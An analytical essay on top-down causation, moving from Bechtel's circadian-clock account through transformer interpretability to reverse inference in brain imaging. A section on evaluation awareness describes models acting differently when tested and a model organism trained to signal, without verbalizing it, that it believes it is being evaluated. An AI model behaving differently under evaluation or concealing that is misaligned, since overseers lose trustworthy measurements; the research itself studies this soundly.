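In 2017 Bechtel used constraints to repair the account that he and Craver had illustrated with the tennis match. He first needed a way to identify the parts of a whole. He represents a system as a network of nodes joined by arrows and looks for modules, groups of nodes with many links among themselves and fewer to the outside. One measure is the clustering coefficient, the share of possible links between a node's neighbors that exist. Four neighbors form six pairs, so if three of those pairs are linked, the node's coefficient is 0.5. A module counts as a mechanism if its nodes together produce the phenomenon under study.

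Feedback gives such a module changing states, and its parts respond differently in different states. Bechtel's main example is the effect of light on the clock. A signal from the retina increases *Per* transcription in the SCN, but the result depends on the hour:

| Time of the light pulse | State of the clock | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Day | *Per* transcription is already at its maximum | None |
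| Early night | Transcription is falling | Light keeps it going longer and delays the clock |
| Late night | Transcription is beginning to rise | Light speeds up the rise and advances the clock |

The same input to the same genes has three different results depending on the state of the whole system, and Bechtel regards this dependence as the mark of top-down causation.

He uses "constraint" to mean the organization of the parts. He says that causal influences spread through the network over time, whereas the whole constrains its parts at a given moment, because the relations among them limit what each part can do.

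Bechtel thinks this also answers Kim. The laws of motion predict where a marble will roll only given a slope, and they don't imply that there is one. Since the possible constraints are endless, he concludes that the physical is "far from closed". But Kim's third premise is only that physical events have physical causes, not that laws alone determine what happens. The slope is physical, and so are the connections in the SCN, which Kim's N already includes.

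The modules are less clear-cut than Bechtel needs them to be. Researchers have found hundreds of other genes that affect the clock when their activity is reduced. Bechtel leaves these genes outside the clock because they have fewer links to its core parts, and he says that modules give this boundary a principled basis. Yet in *Mechanists Must be Holists Too!* he says that what counts as part of the clock is partly up to scientists. He also describes close ties between the clock and metabolism. When a cell runs low on energy, for instance, an enzyme called AMPK marks CRY for destruction, which weakens the clock's feedback. Clustering comes in degrees, so the clock's boundary depends on how many links a part must have to be included. This doesn't make the clock unreal, but it is awkward for the claim that the clock as a whole has effects that a slightly larger or smaller whole does not.

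### Control, compatibility and self-maintenance

Winning and Bechtel give constraints a more active role. In their view, a thing gets its causal powers from its constraints. An enzyme can speed up a particular reaction because its bonds hold it in a particular shape. They also distinguish producing an effect from controlling it. In James Watt's steam engine, steam turns a flywheel. As the wheel speeds up, two spinning arms swing outward and partly close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam. The steam produces the motion, and the arms control it by changing a constraint, the opening of the valve.

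For Winning and Bechtel, a constraint is the basis of a cause's power, and control is a kind of causation. They call the SCN a higher-level controller because it sends timing signals to clocks in the rest of the body. But they add that levels of control are not levels of mechanism. A liver cell is not part of the SCN, so when the SCN resets the cell's clock, it affects something separate from itself. Within the SCN, they locate the adjustable constraints in each neuron's own clock, where other neurons act on them through signals.

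A leech experiment they discuss nevertheless shows how much the surrounding circuit can matter. Briggman and colleagues gave leeches a stimulus that led equally often to swimming and crawling. Changing the voltage of one neuron, number 208, in one direction made swimming more likely, and changing it in the other made crawling more likely. The same manipulation had neither effect when the circuit wasn't responding to the stimulus. What neuron 208 can do thus depends on what the other neurons are doing, but this dependence is not itself an effect of the circuit on the neuron.

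Kistler's version is a direct reply to Kim. He agrees with Craver and Bechtel that apparent downward causation has a causal and a non-causal component, but argues that constitution is not identity and that the analysis needs a *partial* constraint. In the SCN, this might mean that light at dusk delays the clock, and that each neuron's later activity must then be compatible with the delayed rhythm. The constraint is partial because many patterns of neuronal activity would be compatible with that rhythm.

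This constraint seems closest to a background condition. Light is the cause, and the rhythm restricts which outcomes can follow. The restriction appears to add nothing, though, if the laws and the actual states of all the neurons already determine what happens next, because the outcome is then bound to be compatible with the rhythm. Kistler's account shows that a higher-level constraint need not conflict with the completeness of physics, but a constraint that never conflicts with physics might also never add to it. The constraint is more informative about a single neuron, whose own state doesn't determine what it will do because VIP is about to arrive from elsewhere. Knowing the network's rhythm helps to predict when it will arrive.

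In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-Level Causation in Biological Systems* (2013), Mossio, Bich and Moreno look for emergence in living systems as wholes and argue that organisms achieve a "closure of constraints". A set of constraints is closed when each one helps to maintain another and depends on another, so that the set maintains itself. Blood vessels, for example, act as a constraint because they direct the flow of blood without being used up by it. Over a longer time they wear out, and their repair depends on other tissues, which depend on the blood. A riverbank also constrains water, but the river's flow does not reliably repair the bank.

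They treat constraints as causes, and argue that a group of parts has distinctive causal powers because of how the parts are related. But they deny that closure inherently involves a whole acting on its parts, since each constraint can act on the others. Their view therefore gives emergentists less support than it might seem to. Closure also fits the SCN poorly, because the nucleus can't maintain itself. It depends on the heart, lungs and gut for supplies and helps to time their activity, so any closure here belongs to the whole animal.

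### A part that depends on its surroundings

In one case from the retina, the surrounding structure gives a part an ability it would otherwise lack or have only weakly. Anderson, in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, discusses starburst amacrine cells, whose branches spread out in all directions. Each branch responds much more strongly to something moving outward, from the cell's body toward the branch's tip, than to something moving inward.

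Part of the explanation is that calcium channels in the branch amplify the response to outward motion. The rest is the timing of input from other cells. As a spot of light crosses the retina, bipolar cells excite successive points along the branch, and neighboring starburst cells inhibit the branch. The excitation rises and fades quickly, while the inhibition starts later and lasts longer. If the spot moves outward, the excitation builds up before the neighbors' inhibition arrives. If it moves inward, it reaches a neighbor first, so the inhibition is already present when the excitation begins.

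Anderson argues that Craver and Bechtel's picture doesn't fit this arrangement. The branch detects the direction, but most of the mechanism lies outside the branch, and some of it is larger than the branch. The mechanism as a whole isn't selective for any direction, since the same connections make one branch respond to leftward motion and another to rightward motion. He therefore introduces "enabling constraints", physical relations in which some entities change the relative probabilities of what a system may do. He distinguishes enabling constraint from causation, because it holds at a single time and can be mutual, and from constitution, because the entities need not be parts of the system.

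He describes enabling constraints as necessary but not sufficient for a function, which makes them background conditions. That is right for the wiring, which stays the same whichever way the spot moves, but less convincing for the inhibition. The whole explanation depends on whether inhibition reaches the branch before or after excitation, so it describes a sequence of events, and causes also change the probability of an outcome. The neighbors' inhibition looks like an ordinary cause operating against a background of fixed wiring.

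When Hausselt and colleagues blocked the inhibition with drugs, the branches still preferred outward motion, so the neighbors strengthen a preference that the branches already partly have. The retina's direction-selective ganglion cells lose their preference entirely when researchers eliminate the starburst cells. SCN neurons are more like the branches than like the ganglion cells, because most of what makes them oscillate is inside them and the network changes the timing of their oscillations.

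### The test on Bechtel's own clock

In *Are higher mechanistic levels causally autonomous?*, Fazekas and Kertesz test the constraint account on the example Bechtel chose. They ask whether a higher level is causally *autonomous*, meaning that it is not only a cause but also has some causal power that nothing at the lower level has.

They separate three arguments that defenders of mechanisms tend to run together:

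- *Context.* A mechanism's parts can't account for influences from outside it, so those influences must belong to a higher level. Fazekas and Kertesz reply that whatever affects the mechanism from outside has parts too, and one can extend the lower level to include them.
- *Organization.* The same parts could be arranged differently, so the whole must impose the arrangement. They reply that an account of the parts includes where the parts are and how they interact. A description of the parts in isolation was never the right thing to compare with the whole.
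- *Constraints.* The state of the whole limits how the parts respond. Bechtel had made this argument in earlier work, and in 2017 he refined it, with the clock as his evidence.

Bechtel says that the phase of the clock inside a single cell, a state of the whole mechanism, determines how *Per* transcription responds to light. Fazekas and Kertesz answer that the phase is the rise and fall of PER and CRY, which is how biologists define it. When PER and CRY are plentiful, they bind to CLOCK and BMAL1 and reduce transcription. When PER and CRY are scarce, transcription is high and light can't raise it further. Particular molecules impose every limit on the genes. Bechtel himself had written that the phase "just is" these concentrations, and that other parts of the mechanism determine what each part does.

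On their analysis, the constraint is a set of ordinary causes among the parts, and "the state of the whole" is a summary of them. Feedback weakens the case for autonomy because it shows how lower-level events limit later ones.

Their argument seems right about the single cell, and it carries over to the SCN with few changes. The phase of the network is the pattern of phases in its neurons, and a neuron responds to the VIP that reaches it. In the 2005 model, the network affects a neuron only through *F*, an average of what the neurons release. Aton and colleagues (2005) studied SCN neurons from mice that couldn't make VIP. About half of the neurons had no daily rhythm, and the others were out of sync with one another. Daily doses of a drug that activates one of the VIP receptors restored both rhythm and synchrony. The neurons needed a well-timed signal, and it made little difference that the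 signal didn't come from a network.

### What a defender of constraints can still say

Fazekas and Kertesz identify the causal role of a whole with that of its organized parts, and then require the whole to have a power that the organized parts lack. No whole could meet that requirement, so the clock would fail it whatever biologists discovered. They argue that anyone who uses mechanistic explanation is committed to the identity. They also draw a milder conclusion from it than some of their allies do, holding that higher-level things are real and have effects, and that research on them can yield generalizations that a molecular description would miss.

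The best reply drops the claim to unique powers and treats the organization as a cause. Amin relies on Lauren Ross's criteria for causal constraints, and the wiring of the SCN meets most of them. It is relatively fixed while the neurons' activity changes, it limits which combinations of phases can last, and it shapes the neurons' rhythms without starting them. Researchers can also change it. Dispersing the neurons alters much else about their surroundings, so a drug that blocks the VIP receptors would be more precise. If blocking the receptors lets a neuron's period drift from 24 hours back to 22, then the coupling helped cause the 24-hour period. Since no single neuron is a coupled network, a feature of the whole has made a difference to a part.

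This reply is sound but limited, and it doesn't need the claim that physics is incomplete. One of Ross's criteria requires a constraint to be external to the process it limits. The coupling fails this criterion if the process is the synchronized rhythm, because the exchange of VIP is a stage of that rhythm. If the process is one neuron's cycle, the coupling is external, but it is then unclear whether a whole is acting on its own part. The rest of the network is acting on the neuron, through molecules that cross the space between them. Craver and Bechtel could accept this without changing their view. So could Fazekas and Kertesz, who would assign the coupling to the lower level because it consists of relations among neurons.

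How to classify the clock's influence on its neurons is still disputed, and biologists can proceed without settling that, but not without the coupling between neurons. In Aton's dish, the researchers' schedule set the timing, whereas in a living SCN the common period comes from all the neurons' different periods and how strongly each neuron affects the others. A biologist who recorded one neuron for a year, along with every molecule of VIP that reached it, would know why that neuron ran at 24 hours but not why the VIP kept arriving on time.

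## Whether a change of prompt changes a transformer's behavior or only its input

A researcher can save every activation in a language model, whereas nobody can record every molecule that reaches a neuron in a living brain. She can also run the same prompt again and get almost exactly the same numbers, and she knows precisely what she changed between two runs. In a prompt contrast, she changes some of the words. This may change only the model's input and not what the model does, although it is natural to describe it as making the model do something different and watching its attention heads respond.

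### Completing a sentence with the right name

Much research on attention heads uses one simple task and one early model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

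Each prompt had a partner with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Because no name occurred twice, the partner had no single right answer.

Three groups of heads do most of the work on the two-name prompt:

- *Duplicate token heads* operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
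- *S-inhibition heads* (the S stands for "subject") operate at the final "to". They attend to the second "John" and reduce the attention that the name mover heads give to that name.
- *Name mover heads* also operate at the final "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of whatever name they attend to.

On the three-name prompt, the duplicate token heads have no earlier copy of the name to attend to. To test whether such differences matter, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a two-name prompt but replaced a head's output with its output on the matching three-name prompt, a technique called patching. They then measured the gap between the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gap was normally about 3.56, which makes "Mary" some 35 times as probable as "John", and patching an important head changed it considerably. They identified a "circuit"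 of 26 heads. When they replaced every other head's output with its average over three-name prompts, 87 percent of the gap remained. The contrasting prompts supplied the activations, but the evidence for the circuit comes from patching, which is a bottom-up experiment.

Later work has made the circuit look less complete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's answers with the full model's on each prompt. The circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 on 99.5 percent of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. On the rest of GPT-2's errors, the circuit gave the right answer. On a fresh set of prompts, the circuit reproduced 14.2 percent of GPT-2's errors, and 75.1 percent once selected heads that had been left out were restored at particular positions, so some of the omitted heads do affect GPT-2's behavior.

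*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the circuit's score also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a measure of how much of the gap the circuit preserves was 0.956 with average activations but 0.644 with activations from individual three-name prompts. GPT-2 prefers the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time if an extra sentence repeats "Mary" as well as "John". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that on prompts of this sort, the circuit does better than the full model it is meant to explain. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two repeated names, but the circuit's definition cuts that head off from everything except the second "John".

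A model may have more than one circuit for a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that each do the task perfectly with every other connection set to zero. Only 4.1 percent of the connections in either set are in both. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the intact model has many mechanisms for the task. The experiment more directly shows that each set is sufficient on its own, since a set may work differently when the other connections are set to zero.

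These revisions concern which heads matter to the answer, and comparing prompts alone cannot determine that. They do not cast doubt on the finding that repeating a name changes what certain heads do.

### Why the mapping stays the same

Let *f* be the function that takes a prompt *x* and returns a probability for every possible next token. The weights *w* determine which function it is:

next-token probabilities = *f*(*x*; *w*)

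A behavior, in the strict sense, is the mapping from prompts to outputs with the weights fixed. Researchers usually restrict this mapping to one kind of prompt. Zhang and colleagues define a task by a range of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) use the idea of a function more generally, defining a causal mechanism as a function that turns causes into effects.

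A prompt contrast compares *f*(*x*₁; *w*) with *f*(*x*₂; *w*). The input changes, and usually the output does too, but the weights *w* stay the same, so the mapping from input to output does too. Baumgartner and Casini drew this distinction between changing the input and changing the mapping for the tapped worm. It is clearer for a transformer, because a tap might change the worm slightly, while a prompt leaves GPT-2's weights exactly as they were.

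Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend experiments with prompts as a kind of behavioral science and mention that prompting does not alter a model's internals. This is true of the weights but not of the activations, which is why the activations are worth recording.

The prompt affects the early heads, which affect the later heads, which affect the output probabilities. The duplicate token heads respond to the second "John", but the model's choice of "Mary" does not affect them because the network computes it several layers later. So the contrast between prompts doesn't support the idea that a whole acts on its parts, unless something other than the mapping from prompts to probabilities can count as the behavior.

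### A single episode of answering

One candidate for the behavior is a single episode in which the model completes a particular sentence. That episode would not have happened without the prompt, and the attention heads' activity is part of it.

Some recent research does study single episodes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. If the repeated name comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a parallel pair", and a name mover head responds to that mark. If the repeated name comes second, this signal would pick out the wrong person, and the same name mover head receives quite different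 signals. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.)

A researcher who records attention heads with one name order and patches them with the other could combine parts of two different mechanisms. Baumgartner and Casini saw the same danger in combining experiments on worms in different states. This is a good reason to take episodes seriously. The researcher can avoid the danger by using the same prompt in all her experiments.

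As with the tapped worm, though, the episode isn't a whole that acts on its parts, because the attention heads' activity is just a stage of it. Also, a researcher who changes the prompt starts a second episode and compares it with the first, rather than changing the first.

### The same question with a different task

The task is a more promising candidate. Suppose a prompt contains an instruction and a question. If the instruction is to name a country's capital, the question "Egypt" should lead to "Cairo", and if it is to name the country's continent, the same question should lead to "Africa". The model treats the question differently in the two cases, much as a person would after switching tasks.

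The mathematics partly supports this reply. For any fixed instruction, there is a narrower mapping from questions to answers:

*g*(*q*) = *f*(*c* followed by *q*; *w*)

Changing the instruction changes *g* but not *f*. Someone who counts the instruction as part of the system and the question as the input can therefore correctly say that changing the instruction changes the system's behavior. Companies treat the instruction in much the same way when they put a fixed "system prompt" before everything a user types.

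But if *g* is the behavior, the whole that has it is the network together with the instruction already in it. Its parts include the activations at the instruction's positions, which later positions draw on through attention. A new instruction changes those activations directly, and they then affect the heads that process the question. So the researcher has changed *g* by changing some of the parts, and those parts affect the others through ordinary causation between parts.

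Treating "the task" as a higher-level cause of what the heads do is also problematic. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave several models about 50 simple tasks, each conveyed in two ways. One prompt gave an instruction, and the other gave worked examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, and left the model to continue the pattern.

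To find the attention heads that mattered, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts on which the model succeeded. They then inserted that average into a run whose prompt gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 with the largest effects for examples. The two sets shared only 7 heads in two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in two with 8 billion.

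Woodward requires a higher-level cause to have the same effect however its details are realized. "The task is now to name capitals" fails this condition if the effect is the activity of particular attention heads, because that activity depends on how the researcher conveyed the task. It may still meet the condition if the effect is the model's answer, since different prompts for the task can lead to "Cairo".

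The small overlap may exaggerate the difference somewhat. A head that ranked 15th with examples and 25th with instructions would count as unshared. Davidson and colleagues found that the effects of instructions were spread more thinly across heads, which makes any cutoff less meaningful. Still, the heads they found for instructions were more useful for processing examples than the heads for examples were for processing instructions, which is hard to explain if both prompts use a single mechanism for the task.

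### Behavior present and behavior absent

A prompt contrast may compare a model that is doing a task with one that isn't, just as the biomedical researchers Baetu describes compare tapped worms with untapped ones. On the three-name prompts, GPT-2 is not picking out the name that occurs once, because all three names occur once.

This describes the experiment fairly, but the three-name prompts give the network no occasion for the behavior. The mapping is still in place, and the same weights would produce "Mary" if the next prompt called for it. The network also processes the sentence's grammar and gives some names a high probability, as it does on two-name prompts. Wang and colleagues chose the three-name prompts partly because averaging over them keeps the information that a head is passing on a name while removing information about which name it is.

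What counts as "absent" therefore depends on the comparison. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of uninformative prompt: strings of tokens sampled from the model, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for some other task. An instruction for another task still conveys that there is a task to do, so comparing against it cancels out whatever the heads do for tasks in general and leaves only what is specific to this task. A comparison with ordinary text also picks up what the heads do for tasks in general. In this study the choice made little difference to which heads ranked highest, but it could matter in another.

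### A network with three units

A toy network makes it clear what such a comparison can miss. It has two inputs and three units. Unit *h*₁ copies the first input and unit *h*₂ copies the second. Unit *h*₃ is always 1. The output is *h*₁ × *h*₃, so nothing depends on *h*₂. A researcher changes the inputs from (0,0) to (1,1) and records everything:

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
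| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output has changed, and so have *h*₁ and *h*₂. If she lists the units that changed, she will include *h*₂, which is idle, and leave out *h*₃, which is needed. She can correct the list with bottom-up experiments. With the inputs at (1,1), setting *h*₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting *h*₃ to 0 changes it to 0.

She could also have discovered that *h*₂ wasn't responsible for the change in output by changing one input at a time. Changing only the second input changes *h*₂ but not the output, and changing only the first changes the output but not *h*₂. She made the mistake because she changed both inputs at once.

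Contrasting inputs won't expose *h*₃, because it is 1 for every input. Some bottom-up experiments will miss it too, because replacing *h*₃ with its average or with its value from another input leaves it at 1. The experimenter has to set it to a value it never normally takes, such as 0. Wang and colleagues sensibly avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of the network may rely on a unit's average as a constant, and their results with zeros were noisy. But in the toy network, she needs to find that reliance on a constant.

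In a similar case, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) contrasts each of GPT-2's name-completion prompts with a copy in which the two names are swapped, so that "Mary" is now the repeated name and "John" the right answer. The repeated name stays in the same position, however, and Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate token heads and the related induction heads mostly pass on position. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, the figure was less than 8 percent. Someone who only swapped the names would therefore see little sign that these heads were needed.

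Unit *h*₃ is a component because it contributes to the output. But no input affects it, so it fails the top-down half of mutual manipulability, as the bottom bracket of a bicycle does.

The unit *h*₃ is the only one that a change of input cannot affect, and its value determines the network's mapping from input to output. If someone fixes *h*₃ at a number *k*, the output becomes *k* times the first input. The network then copies that input when *k* is 1, reverses its sign when *k* is −1, and outputs 0 whatever the input is when *k* is 0.

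### Being tested, or looking like a test

In real prompts, changing two things at once is the more common problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) lists typical contrasts. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These prompts also differ in medium, reader and probably length. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses much cleaner pairs that differ by one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".

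Clean pairs of prompts are hard to make when the property of interest belongs to the whole situation, such as whether a model is being tested. If models act differently in tests, the tests are a poor guide to how they will act in use. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to measure how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for version 4.5. Yet version 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for version 4.5.

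Researchers therefore look for a difference in the activations. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. But many benchmark questions have lettered options and fixed templates, which users' messages seldom have, so the probe could tell them apart by format alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties. She used test questions in their usual format and ordinary user requests, matched for length, with 1,076 of each. She then had another model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. For tests in a conversational format, she took the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark. One probe learned only from the usual contrast, and another learned from all four groups. The table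 gives the share of each group that the probes classified as tests, from activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

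The usual probe had learned to recognize a format. A formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect on it, so layout seems to be what matters. As with *h*₂, but on a larger scale, two things changed together and the researchers named the result after the one that interested them.

The experiment is convincing about the usual probe but much less so about its replacement. Devbunova concludes from the last column that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer reveals the answer. That seems too strong, because the conversational "tests" are the first lines of ordinary dialogues, and the only thing that makes them tests is that they come from a benchmark. A probe that classifies all of them correctly has more likely learned what that benchmark's dialogues look like.

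Her result also counts against some attempted remedies. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrites test questions to resemble real use. It generates seven versions of each question and keeps the one that a probe rates most like real use. If the probe mainly detects format, this procedure mainly selects versions for their format.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, started from better-matched prompts. They used 16 pairs of the form "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the average activations for one side from the average for the other to get a direction in activation space, then measured how far new prompts lay along it. In all six models they studied, the best layer separated test prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the new prompts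 were benchmark items and users' messages, which again differ in format, so this result doesn't show that the direction tracks testing itself.

### Changing the mapping

Besides using a direction like this to classify, researchers can add it to a model's activations while the model is running, and they then call it a steering vector. The simplest method that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and add the difference to the activations in later runs.

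If an experimenter adds the same vector whatever the prompt, the network computes a different function of *x* and will give different answers even to prompts she has never tried. Editing the weights does this too. Many layers already add a constant to their output, and that constant is one of the weights, so adding a fixed vector at every position is the same as changing that constant.

Donnelly and colleagues tested how changing a model's weights, prompts and activations affected a single outcome, how often it produced the sign §. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed any mention of this in the model's written reasoning.

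The new weights had a large effect on some prompts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the original model produced § less than 1 percent of the time and the trained model 90.8 percent, with no added system prompt in either case. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, training alone made no visible difference. The trained model's rates there depended on what else the researchers did:

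| Condition on HarmBench | Answers with § |
|---|---|
| No added system prompt | 0.0% |
| System prompt names the model as one of the fictional family | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a statement that this is an evaluation | 94.3% |
| The family prompt, plus a vector toward "evaluation" | 40.8% |
| The family prompt, plus a vector toward "deployment" | 0.2% |

The added statement changed the output more than the vector did, but only the vector changed the mapping *f*. The size of a change in output therefore doesn't show whether the mapping has changed. The same function can produce a very different output when a sentence is added to the prompt.

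Adding a vector is a bottom-up experiment, because the researcher sets the activity of certain parts. If she also records the heads in later layers, she learns how some parts affect others. Editing weights changes how the parts respond to one another, as rewiring the worm does. In both cases she changes the mapping by changing the parts, so neither is a manipulation of the whole that then acts on the parts. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the researcher specifies only the outputs she wants and an algorithm finds the weights. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), for example, fine-tunes GPT-2 small on versions of the name-completion task and looks for the circuit again at each stage.

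A vector's effects are also weaker evidence about ordinary prompts than they appear. The vector in the HarmBench experiment came from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment, and adding it made § much more or less frequent. The researchers also used the same direction to predict which ordinary prompts would lead to §, based on activations just before the model began its reasoning. Its median score on four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. It scored 0.931 on one benchmark, BBH, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted § with a score of 0.973.

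Heidari and colleagues found the same split. They rated how openly a model showed awareness of being tested on a scale from 0 to 3, and adding their direction raised the rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. But a prompt's natural position along the direction was almost unrelated to that rating, with correlations below 0.19 in every model.

These directions fail the matching requirement that Craver and colleagues set for bottom-up and top-down experiments. Pushing the activations along them changes the output, but when only the prompt changes, the activations don't vary along them in step with the output. In the § experiment, the researchers added the vector at six layers, each time at 10 to 12 percent of the size of the activations, which may have produced states that no prompt would. Although adding the vector controls the output, there is little sign so far that the model uses the direction otherwise.

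A steering vector also depends on the format of the contrasting prompts used to compute it. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors trained on the same data with different prompt templates had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, but their average effects on the models were similar. With each template, steering shifted behavior the opposite way from the one intended in 29 to 43 percent of test cases.

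## Inferring what a brain area or a model unit does from when it is active

In a prompt contrast, the researcher sets a task and looks for activity that goes with it. She may then be tempted to reason in the other direction and treat that activity, wherever it appears, as a sign that the task is under way. Probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested rely on this step. Neuroscientists call it reverse inference and have argued about it for two decades, mostly in connection with brain imaging, which was Craver and Bechtel's own example of a top-down experiment.

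### What a subtraction shows

Much of the brain is active during any task, so a scan of someone reading doesn't by itself show which activity has to do with reading. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* describes the usual experimental design, in which volunteers do a target task that involves the mental process of interest and a control task that leaves it out. Researchers then take the oxygen supply at each place in the brain during the target task and subtract the supply there during the control task. For example, a region toward the back of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards.

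This result supports a forward claim, that a certain task activates a certain area, but only relative to the control task. Words differ from checkerboards in their shapes and in having sounds and meanings, and the subtraction doesn't show which of these the region responds to. The subtraction also assumes that adding one process leaves the others unchanged.

Some researchers concluded that a brain region identifies the visual forms of words. If the region is also active while people name pictures, someone might infer that they are identifying word forms in that task too. Inferring from an area's activity that a certain process is under way is called reverse inference.

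Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, inferred cognitive processes from brain activity. In one PET study, people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. Another group found more activity in the striatum of mother rats when pups suckled than when the rats received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

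This inference is not deductively valid because the striatum could be active for another reason, just as a street can be wet without rain. The activity is still evidence, though, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how strong the evidence from a scan is.

### How strongly activity in Broca's area indicates language

Let L mean that a task involves language, and A that a given area is active. The probability of language given the activity is:

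P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

P(L) is the prior, the probability of language before anyone looks at the scan. Forward experiments on language estimate P(A | L). But the rule also requires P(A | not L), the chance that the area is active without language, which can't be estimated from experiments on language alone.

Poldrack estimated both rates from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between conditions from 749 papers. He marked out a cube 20 millimeters wide in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language, and counted the comparisons that reported activity there:

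| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 percent). The ratio of these rates, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. If the prior probability that a comparison involves language is 0.5, activity in the area raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

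The result also depends on the prior. Only 27 percent of all the comparisons in BrainMap concerned language, compared with 45 percent of the 365 that activated the cube. With a prior of 10 percent, the same activity would raise the probability only to about 20 percent. Researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process in question, and in those cases the prior tends to be low.

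These figures are rough. BrainMap classifies experiments by broad kinds of task, so "language study" has to stand in for "language processing", even though people may also use language in other tasks, such as by talking to themselves while doing arithmetic. The entries also record differences in activity between conditions, so a comparison of two language tasks can cancel out activity that both produce. This may partly explain why the first rate is only 19 percent. The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimeters wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimeters wide.

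Poldrack's cube also sat at the same coordinates for everyone, although people's brains differ. Researchers can instead give each volunteer a short "localizer" task, typically reading sentences and lists of non-words, and find the areas of that person's brain that respond more to the sentences. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue from such work that a network of frontal and temporal areas is selective for language. If they are right, activity in that network is much better evidence of language processing than activity in Poldrack's cube. Researchers still debate this selectivity, and some critics think the case for it relies too much on imaging.

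### Comparing hypotheses and decoding whole patterns

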